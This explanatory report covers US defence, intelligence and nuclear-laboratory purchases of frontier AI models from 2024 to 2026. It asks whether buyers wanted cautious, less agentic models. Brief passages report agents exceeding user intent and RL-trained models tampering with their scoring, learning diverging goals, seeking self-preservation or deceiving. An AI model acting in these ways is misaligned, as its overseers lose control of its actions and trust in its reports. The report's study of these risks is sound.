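# Government and national-security purchases of frontier AI models, 2024–2026

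## What governments buy when they buy a frontier model

Since 2024, defence, intelligence and civilian agencies have bought access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In the United States, the main suppliers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They sell large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text, code or actions in response to requests. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court issued the order in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives its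 whole workforce a version of Google's Gemini. It later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

These purchases bear on a proposal by some AI safety researchers that developers build AI deliberately more limited than the leading commercial products. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. They argue that society will need such trustworthy systems as the stakes rise, naming war as one example. Anthony Aguirre makes a related case for "Tool AI", which people can reliably control, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He tells national-security officials that AI inside weapons and command systems has to be trustworthy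 and secure, and that in his view current AI is neither.

Both are arguments about what buyers should want. Proposals for safer AI are more promising if buyers with much at stake would also choose the cautious product when they could. Armed forces and intelligence services are a natural test of this, because their mistakes can kill people and they have long demanded secure and controllable equipment.

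### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and agents

Developers make a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Each prediction error slightly changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. This stage does not reward the model for completing tasks.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer sets the model tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A score might reflect which of two replies a human rater preferred, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a program passes its tests. Chat models already had some RL based on human preferences before 2025, so "less RL-trained" is a matter of degree.

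An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work on a task over many steps with little direction between them. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and work as an agent when someone connects it to tools. The District Court listed as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals and that this risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

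Advocates of cautious AI worry about reinforcement learning because it trains a model to seek goals, and developers cannot specify goals precisely. Bengio and colleagues write that a model may satisfy the letter of an instruction but not its purpose, learn a goal that matches the intended one during testing but diverges from it in use, or tamper with its scoring. They do not regard pretraining alone as safe either, since a model that imitates human writing could pick up human self-preservation and deceit.

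Developers' own documents show that the frontier models on sale in 2025 and 2026 were reasoning models. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a safety report that accompanies a release, describes the company's 2025 reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeat the statement. The GPT-5.4 card also says that OpenAI trained the model for agent work, teaching it when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer and how to undo its own changes after a long task without destroying the user's. Federal agencies could buy GPT-5.4 through Amazon's cloud services, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*.

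xAI described the change of method most directly. For Grok 3 it had scaled up pretraining. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement for the next model, the company turned to scaling up reinforcement learning and advertised built-in tool use. Google reports in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* that it used RL with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and it tested the successor on agentic tool use, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

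There is less evidence for Claude. The District Court mentioned "various model training or 'alignment' techniques" without naming reinforcement learning, though it did find that Claude can work as an agent. All these documents describe commercial releases, which a developer may alter before a government receives them.

### What "conservative" can mean

A *conservative tier* is any model or setting that someone, out of caution, keeps less capable, less agentic, older or trained with less reinforcement learning. People tend not to distinguish these properties, because an old chatbot seems to have all of them. A buyer can also accept limits by contract, which restrict what its staff may do without changing the model.

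Suppose an agency can choose between a 2023 chat model and a 2026 agent with its tools turned off. The chat model is less capable and has had far less RL training, but a programmer can connect it to tools and it will then act, if clumsily. The 2026 model cannot act outside the conversation without tools, so it is the less agentic choice in that setting. However, turning off its tools does not remove any bad habits it may have learned from RL. The agency might sensibly choose the 2026 model if it is worried about unauthorised actions, or the chat model if it is worried about hidden goals.

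Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that xAI's Grok 4 Fast uses the same parameters whether or not the customer turns on its step-by-step reasoning. A customer who turns reasoning off gets quicker answers from the same model, which xAI trained "end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning".

Size is also a poor guide to how a model was trained. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper version; and Luna, the fastest. An agency that takes Terra gets less capability, but Terra belongs to the same RL-trained family, and the agency may have chosen it just for its price. The less capable model can even be the less restricted one. OpenAI wrote that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the safeguards also hinder legitimate users, the company lets people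 retry a request on a lower-capability model.

Older models are not consistently more cautious than newer ones. In tests of agentic coding, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than the older GPT-5.5, although still rarely. The next release reversed the pattern. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised scope more reliably. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own products, but they are enough to show that an older model is not necessarily safer.

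A usage policy lists uses of a model that the customer agrees with the developer to avoid. The District Court found that the policy covering the Pentagon's use of Claude was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically, and that Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. How strict a policy is, or whether there is one at all, therefore doesn't determine how capable an agent the agency can run. A buyer that objects to a usage policy has shown what it thinks about a supplier's authority over its operations, but not what it thinks about agents.

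### How a US purchase works

A Pentagon purchase often starts with a prototype agreement, formally an "other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes it as a flexible but binding way to fund research and prototypes outside many of the rules for ordinary contracts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed four with frontier developers in the summer of 2025. Anthropic described its own as a two-year agreement "with a $200 million ceiling".

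A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, not a payment and often not a commitment to pay. The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI at $200 million, but HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, about a hundredth of that. Headlines about $200 million purchases are therefore weak evidence of how much a buyer wanted the product.

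The supplier and its software also need security approval. The District Court found that Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting. Cloud services have a government-wide review called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels, which set how sensitive the data in a system may be. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) explains that Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but still requires specific safeguards. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Classified data requires separate, stricter approval.

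Individual networks then need an authorisation to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that this routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months or longer. In the Army, approval for an office network does not carry over to equipment in the field, so each needs its own assessment.

Agency staff can use a frontier model through a commercial cloud, a website such as GenAI.mil, or a defence contractor's software. Civilian agencies can also buy under price agreements that the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing office, negotiates for all of them.

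The steps do not always come in this order, so the date an agreement was signed is a poor guide to when use began. Defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude a year before the CDAO signed its agreement with Anthropic, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a government-specific version through Anthropic's partner companies.

Updates restart part of the process. Developers release new models every few months, so a model that spends half a year in review may be out of date by the time staff first use it. A person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop, a trade publication, that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil arrived on GenAI.mil with an earlier model and that GPT-5.6 Terra was promised soon. Such delays give a government an older model even though nobody has decided it is better. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered that new models reach its networks within 30 days of public release.

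### What a purchase can show

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices because choosing, unlike stating a preference, means giving something up. Applying this method to government AI purchases requires three kinds of records, which may not match: what officials wrote in memoranda and requirements, the agreements they signed, and what their staff could use.

A government that preferred the most capable agent would demand the newest models in writing, fund agentic features, or press a supplier to remove limits. In an early example from June 2025, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the OpenAI award would "prototype agentic workflows", going beyond the language models the Pentagon already had. The intended tasks were routine ones that a personal assistant might do.

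A preference for caution takes more evidence to show. The buyer would need to have two models cleared and available, choose the weaker, older or less agentic one, and give unreliability or loss of control as the reason. Turning off tools for sensitive work on those grounds would also count, as would paying extra for an independent system to check an agent's actions. An old model on a government network isn't evidence of caution without a stated reason, since slow paperwork or a tight budget could also explain it. ChatGPT Mil is ambiguous in this way. In a press release that DefenseScoop quoted, Pentagon officials described its core as chat, files and projects, with further features "sequenced over time". Staff began with something closer to a chatbot than an agent, but the wording suggests a phased rollout more than a decision against agents.

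Governments may also want different models for different tasks. Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want to use the GenAI.mil models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). An OpenAI official suggested drafting transport requests and reconciling supply records instead. A ministry that gives its clerks the strongest available model shows what it prefers for clerical work. It may want something quite different where lives depend on the answer, and the supposition behind Scientist AI is about those cases.

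Government buyers are limited most by what developers sell, and no developer sold a frontier-level model without reinforcement learning (RL) in 2025 or 2026. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had examined how a pure predictor might compete. If training after pretraining leaves a model essentially a predictor, using it cautiously as one differs little from standard practice, but if that training turns the model into something else, the cautious approach requires developers to stop or substantially change the training. Developers instead expanded RL, so a government that wanted a powerful pure predictor would have had to commission one.

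Scientist AI was not for sale either. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, and its researchers were still doing so in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany nevertheless committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The money is a research grant, and caution was not the only motive for it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented it as an investment in "sovereign AI capacity". One of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee for Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A government that buys the most capable agent today could therefore still want Scientist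 AI once it is available.

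## The first classified deployments, 2024 to early 2025

Three early deployments put frontier models on classified US networks. Microsoft opened an isolated GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies in May 2024, Palantir and Amazon began offering Anthropic's Claude that November, and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models. All three required separating the model from the public internet, and GPT-4 was more than a year old when it arrived. The agencies therefore got what looked like a conservative tier of models, either older or less able to act on the outside world. But secrecy requires the same isolation that a buyer afraid of AI might ask for, so the isolation alone does not show that the agencies were being cautious about AI.

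### GPT-4 without the internet

In early May 2024, Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud that only the US government can reach. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the company had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an existing supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft intended the service for intelligence agencies that wanted to analyse top-secret information. It could answer questions and write code, and about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

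When Microsoft's service went live, the agencies still had to test and accredit it. Neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to Manson's request for comment. The best evidence of what they wanted is a speech from the month before by Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA. She told a security conference that countries were racing to apply generative AI to their intelligence data, and that she wanted the United States to win. The CIA already had a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work and was looking for something that could handle classified information.

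William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said the model was isolated to prevent leaks. He called it static, meaning that it can read files, such as a secret report an analyst wants summarised, but does not learn from them. An ordinary commercial chatbot doesn't change its parameters during a conversation either, but its developer may save the conversation and use it to train a later model, which could then repeat parts of it to other users. On an isolated network, the conversation can't reach the developer.

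Isolation also limits what the model can do. It cannot search the web or call an outside service, so an agent on an isolated network has only the tools installed there. Its general knowledge ends with its training data, which for the original GPT-4 mostly dated from before September 2021. An analyst asking that model about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine would have had to supply the documents. Microsoft described its model only as based on GPT-4, so the agencies may have received a later version with more recent data. Commercial customers get a new model when the developer updates its own servers, but customers on an isolated network keep the old one until someone brings in a replacement and security officials approve it.

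### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

Palantir, a data-analysis company that works mainly for governments and armed forces, already had software on classified networks. On November 7, 2024, it announced with Anthropic and Amazon that "U.S. intelligence and defense agencies" could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside that software, running on Amazon's cloud. The announcement, carried in TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), described the customers as a group.

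Anthropic's models ran in a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that this level covers information up to "secret", one step below the top-secret material that Microsoft's service was built for.

The partners expected agencies to use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and help officials make decisions when time was short, "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, told The Washington Times (2024) that the models would help spy agencies and military officials process data far more effectively. Both accounts came from the companies selling the service. The quoted phrase gives Claude an advisory role, but it describes how officials would use the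 model and does not restrict the model itself.

Two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had released an experimental feature that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. None of the advertised government uses required it. This is weak evidence of what the agencies preferred, because the feature was new and Anthropic warned that it made many mistakes.

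By July 2025, Anthropic was describing Claude as part of "mission workflows" on classified networks through Palantir, and national-security agencies were also using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic had built for them. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in 2026 after a dispute over usage terms.

### Reasoning models at a nuclear weapons laboratory

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on a supercomputer called Venado and then move the machine to a classified network. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, developed the first atomic bombs and still helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which oversees it through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA),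 so this purchase was outside the Pentagon.

OpenAI had started the o-series in September 2024 with a preview of o1. It used large-scale RL to train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Earlier chat models had some RL too, but RL was what set the o-series apart from them. If worries about RL deterred any buyers, a laboratory that handles plutonium would probably be among them.

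Los Alamos also knew the product unusually well because it had helped OpenAI assess the reasoning abilities of o1, and the two had studied whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Staff across the national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including designing new materials and quantum algorithms. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, explained the purchase in terms of capability, saying that threats to the country were becoming more complex and that countering them required new technology. Neither organisation's announcement mentioned a simpler or less RL-trained model as an alternative.

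Under the agreement, OpenAI would deploy "o1 or another o-series model", and Venado received the newer and stronger o3. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), reported that OpenAI representatives arrived in May 2025 with an armed escort, carrying the model's parameters in locked metal briefcases. Scientists first used o3 for many kinds of research. By August, Venado was on the classified network, where the laboratory said it would help study the aging of plutonium and develop guardrails against biological threats.

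The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapons scientists depend on simulations and on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that AI might use this data to improve the weapons, for instance by finding a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or parts that are cheaper to manufacture. In this research, scientists can check a suggestion by simulation or experiment before they act on it, so an error would matter far less than in a system that advised on launching the weapons.

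Keating found that staff used o3 much as the public uses ChatGPT, by typing to it from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, the director of high-performance computing, said he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". The staff Keating met were not worried about losing control of AI. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, dismissed comparisons with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and a deputy director of the AI office said he had never discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. Employees might keep their doubts from a visiting reporter, but a nuclear laboratory that had chosen a model for its caution would have good reason to say so.

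The precautions in the arrangement concerned how the model would be used. OpenAI, the supplier, promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. The laboratory's announcement did not repeat this promise.

Los Alamos National Laboratory also had more limited AI. In May 2025, it described models with billions of parameters that its staff had trained on Venado to study how materials fail, which matters for weapons. Such a model only predicts where a crack will spread. The laboratory evidently saw no conflict between building narrow predictors for particular problems and buying a general reasoning model for everything else. No general-purpose predictor of comparable strength to o3 was on sale, so choosing o3 was not a rejection of such predictors.

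An undated headline on Los Alamos National Laboratory's website marks a year of the partnership and says that the laboratories had increased their use of the models on Venado. No published research results show how much o3 contributed to weapons work. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a further agreement with the Department of Energy to explore joint projects. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without giving a version, and o3 appears to be the last one that either side has publicly named. Meanwhile, Lawrence Livermore, which shares Venado, was giving more than 10,000 of its staff access to Claude for work that included nuclear deterrence research.

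The laboratory's next computers are better evidence of its attitude to agents. NNSA (2026) announced in July 2026 that Los Alamos would get two machines, Mission and Vision, which the agency was designing with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chipmaker Nvidia. It listed support for "agentic artificial intelligence (AI) workloads" among the benefits of their processors. Keating had expected both machines that summer, but the NNSA now plans full deployment for 2027 and 2028. The mention of agents in a press release is partly marketing, but the nuclear weapons agency had a chance to shape these machines from the start, and it presented their support for agents as an advantage.

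### Whether the agencies wanted the limits

If the agencies had preferred older models, the models would have stayed old from one deployment to the next. They became newer instead.

| Model | Public release | Arrival | Age on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | About 14 months |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024, revised in October | November 2024 | 5 months, or about two weeks for the revised version |
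| o3 | April 2025 | May 2025 | About a month |

GPT-4 was already an old model when the isolated service went live, mostly because the service took so long to build. Microsoft started work in 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public, and finished in 2024. Less than two weeks after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a newer model that anyone with an internet connection could use. Los Alamos also fell behind the public release, though on a smaller scale. When the laboratory announced on August 28, 2025, that Venado was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model on a classified network, GPT-5 had been out for three weeks.

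These deployments had no internet connection because of the data they handled. No program on a top-secret network, not even a word processor, can use the public internet. Chappell said the isolation was meant to keep secrets from getting out, and Los Alamos National Laboratory said it had always planned to move Venado to a secure network for national-security work. The move cut off scientific projects already under way on the machine, which the laboratory accepted in order to use a strong model on its secret data.

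Isolation may have made these buyers more comfortable with powerful models, because a model that cannot send anything out of the building cannot copy itself to an outside server or attack someone else's computers. An isolated model could still give a scientist a misleading answer, and if staff connected it to tools inside the network, it could damage files there. The records from these three deployments cannot show how much this protection mattered to officials, because the officials did not have the option of running the same model on secret data with an internet connection.

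### Restricting uses and leaving the models alone

In October 2024, two weeks before the Palantir announcement, President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. It told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An accompanying framework listed things they must not do with it, and was the clearest official statement of caution in this period.

Several prohibitions protected civil liberties. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to unlawfully suppress free speech, restrict access to a lawyer, or discriminate. They could not infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, and could infer emotions only for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff.

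Other prohibitions limited how far officials could rely on AI. It could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status. Agencies had to warn readers when they circulated intelligence analysis based solely on AI output, and they could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained oversight. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

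None of this limited how capable, new or heavily RL-trained a model could be. Los Alamos could use o3 to study warhead physics, even though the framework kept AI from replacing people in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The rule on nuclear decisions does amount to a demand for less agentic AI, but only for those decisions. A supplier of cautious AI would find some encouragement in the government's willingness to list tasks it would not delegate, but agencies were free to use the strongest agent they could get for any other task.

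Before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day, though national-security policy tends to carry over between administrations. He left it in place for more than 16 months. On June 5, 2026, he signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the secretary of energy and the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he replaced the old memorandum because it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

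The new memorandum orders a sweeping revision of the Biden-era guardrails on military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. What happens to each item on the 2024 list therefore depends partly on what agencies write in its place, although the Constitution forbids some of the listed conduct anyway. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a more cautious turn, after the administration had given AI companies a relatively free hand. Both readings can be true, because a government can supervise AI developers more closely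 while loosening the rules on its own use of their models.

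## The July 2025 agreements with four developers

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI and grouped them with one it had made to OpenAI in June (CDAO, 2025). Each of the four awards had a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to help the Department develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". The CDAO wanted models that would do part of the work themselves, whereas Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 and the o3 installation at Los Alamos had given analysts and scientists a model to consult.

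According to the same announcement, the office was already offering many of the latest generative models through an Army website to the Joint Staff, the defence secretary's office and the combatant commands, which run military operations around the world. Other staff could use models built into the Department's data platforms. Officials who already had chat models were therefore seeking something more agentic as well. Because they could keep the chat models, the awards do not show which of the two they would choose for a given job.

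### About $8 million out of $800 million

The four agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Pentagon would spend that much only if the CDAO exercised every option in all four, which was not guaranteed, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out. At signing, the Pentagon committed $7,999,992, or about 1 percent of the combined ceiling. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 for each of the three July awards, and the June notice gave the same figure for OpenAI.

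xAI's name does not appear in the July notice. The third recipient is AIQ Phase LLC, a company in San Francisco. The CDAO announced only three new awards that day and the other two went to Anthropic and Google, so AIQ Phase must be the company through which xAI received its award.

Federal spending records show almost no new money since then. By March 31, 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, its entry for the OpenAI agreement, listed one more dollar and one more year than the original agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, the entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase, still listed the original sum when they were last updated in August 2025. The Google figures below come from the award notice.

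| Developer | Money committed, with date of record | End date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| xAI, through AIQ Phase | $1,999,998 (August 2025) | July 2027 |
| Google | $1,999,998 (July 2025) | July 2026, as estimated at signing |

The extra dollar is odd because OpenAI's work grew over the same period. In February 2026 the company signed an amendment extending the agreement to classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI may have taken on the work for a nominal sum, the Pentagon may have paid for it through another contract, or the public record may be incomplete. The older entries for Anthropic and AIQ Phase are even weaker evidence, because they would look the same whether nobody had spent anything under the agreements or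 nobody had updated the records.

Press accounts also disagree about what kind of contracts these were. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described them as "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contracts, under which an agency orders services as it needs them, but the official notice describes each one as a fixed-amount prototype agreement.

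The money was small for the developers. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI had reported revenue of $10 billion a year in June 2025. At that rate, the full $200 million was about a week's revenue, and the $2 million committed at signing was less than two hours' revenue. Two million dollars can pay engineers to adapt an existing model, but not to train a new frontier model. If the CDAO had wanted a strong model with less RL, which no developer was selling, these agreements would not have bought one. The office described its approach as "commercial-first", so it expected to start from products the companies already sold.

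### What the Pentagon asked for

In an agentic workflow, an AI agent does some of the steps in a job. For example, an agent in a supply office might notice a shortage of spare parts, find some at another base and file the transfer request.

The award notices call for "prototype frontier AI capabilities" in "warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means the administrative side of the Department) and do not mention agents. The request for agents comes from the CDAO's press release and from an unnamed official in the office, who said in June that agentic workflows were needed "to increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. At least one supplier responded with a specific product, although "agentic" was a fashionable word in 2025 and might have meant little in a press release.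 Jim Kelly, who runs federal sales at Google's public-sector business, said the company would supply agents through a service called Agentspace, along with its own AI training chips, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). A list the CDAO drew up in 2024 for another AI programme suggests some possible areas. Its warfighting areas included command and control, operational planning, logistics, intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous systems, and weapons development and testing, and its enterprise management areas included finance, personnel, health records, legal compliance and procurement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence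 (AI) for military command and control* (2025) likewise named command and control, cyber operations and uncrewed systems as areas for the July awards.

OpenAI described tamer uses, including improving health care for service members and their families, simplifying how officials look at purchasing data, and supporting cyber defence. Every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policy, which then prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. That policy would have excluded at least one item on the CDAO's 2024 list. The two sides could sign anyway because they had not yet settled what OpenAI would build. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and that the pilot was meant to explore them, possibly leading to a production agreement.

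From the start, the CDAO named capability as an aim, writing that the awards would help the companies apply American industry's "most advanced AI capabilities" to national-security problems. The suppliers advertised accordingly. OpenAI promised government customers its "most capable" models. Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk’s xAI* reported that on the day of the awards xAI launched a suite for government customers that included Grok 4, its newest flagship. Grok 4 was less than a week old and had been trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Anthropic pointed to Claude Gov and to an accredited edition of its product for businesses.

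### What the released contracts contain

The Intercept published more details in September 2026, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the pages.

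The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", wording broad enough to cover almost anything an armed force does. All four agreements also contain language on the expected "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This makes the agreements closer to a joint development project than to a software subscription.

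#### Sharing information in both directions

All four agreements have a clause on information sharing. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its operations and the threats it faces, share its plans for adopting AI, and provide datasets for testing models on military tasks. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, how others use them and where the technology is heading, and comment on its strategy for adopting frontier AI. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries of the United States use AI, and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Some of the meetings are classified.

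Under the agreements, the developers advise the Pentagon on how to buy and use their own products. This helps officials, because few people outside the companies know what the next models will be able to do. But a company whose best product is an agent has little reason to recommend something less agentic. The idea for any conservative tier would probably have to come from the Pentagon's own staff or from independent advisers.

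Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of machine learning, told The Intercept that the documents seemed to be the first to describe this collaboration explicitly. In her view, they show engineers working with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages support her first point better than her second, because they mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, which can serve those purposes, but do not describe a weapon or a targeting system.

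#### Test datasets

A test dataset, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a way to score the answers. For example, an analyst might collect 500 old intelligence reports, write down what a competent reader should conclude from each, and count how often a model reaches the same conclusion. Commercial benchmarks contain few tasks like this, so a developer that receives military benchmarks can find weaknesses it would otherwise miss.

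Once a developer has the tasks, it can train on them, and a high score may then show only that the model has learned this particular test. To keep the test fair, the Pentagon would have to hold some tasks back. Reinforcement learning also requires scored tasks, so the clause could lead to models with more of this training on military work, although nothing The Intercept published shows whether any company used the datasets this way.

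#### Tabletop exercises and risk forecasts

The companies' engineers and policy experts also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined scenario and decide what they would do at each stage. The scenario might be a crisis in which an agent has given two headquarters conflicting reports. The exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to switch the agent off, or that officers trust its summaries too readily, but it can't measure how often the agent gives conflicting reports.

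Risk forecasting is the part of the contracts closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The companies agreed to forecast the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises and reduce those risks. The officials who signed this clause evidently accepted that new models might bring new dangers, and expected to be dealing with those models soon. Nothing in the published text states that a worrying forecast would delay an upgrade or keep the Pentagon on an older model.

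Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts the value of such forecasts. She told The Intercept that those published so far offer little evidence and tend to dwell on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the dangers of their own products and would prefer independent assessment. A developer knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders cannot find out, so its forecasts could still be useful alongside independent tests. Without those tests, officials would have trouble judging whether a forecast was candid.

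### Looking for a demand for caution

The Intercept reports that the companies agreed to provide access to their best language models. None of the contract passages it has published asks for a model that is older, less agentic or trained with less reinforcement learning. The published passages also set no reliability threshold, such as requiring a model to answer 99 percent of test questions correctly before staff could use it for a certain task, or limiting how often an agent may exceed its instructions. The agreements provide for test datasets, but the published text doesn't include a passing score.

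One document does specify how a model should behave. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document describes OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but that OpenAI and the Pentagon call it a draft and say they dropped that wording before signing. A refusal rate measures how often a model declines a request, not how often its answers are right.

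The redactions limit what anyone can conclude from this. As the projects grew, amendments added new items to what the companies had to deliver, and the government redacted the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Those descriptions could easily include a performance standard. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, also has a fully redacted section headed "System Oversight". It might limit what an agent may do without approval, or it might only set out who attends meetings. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

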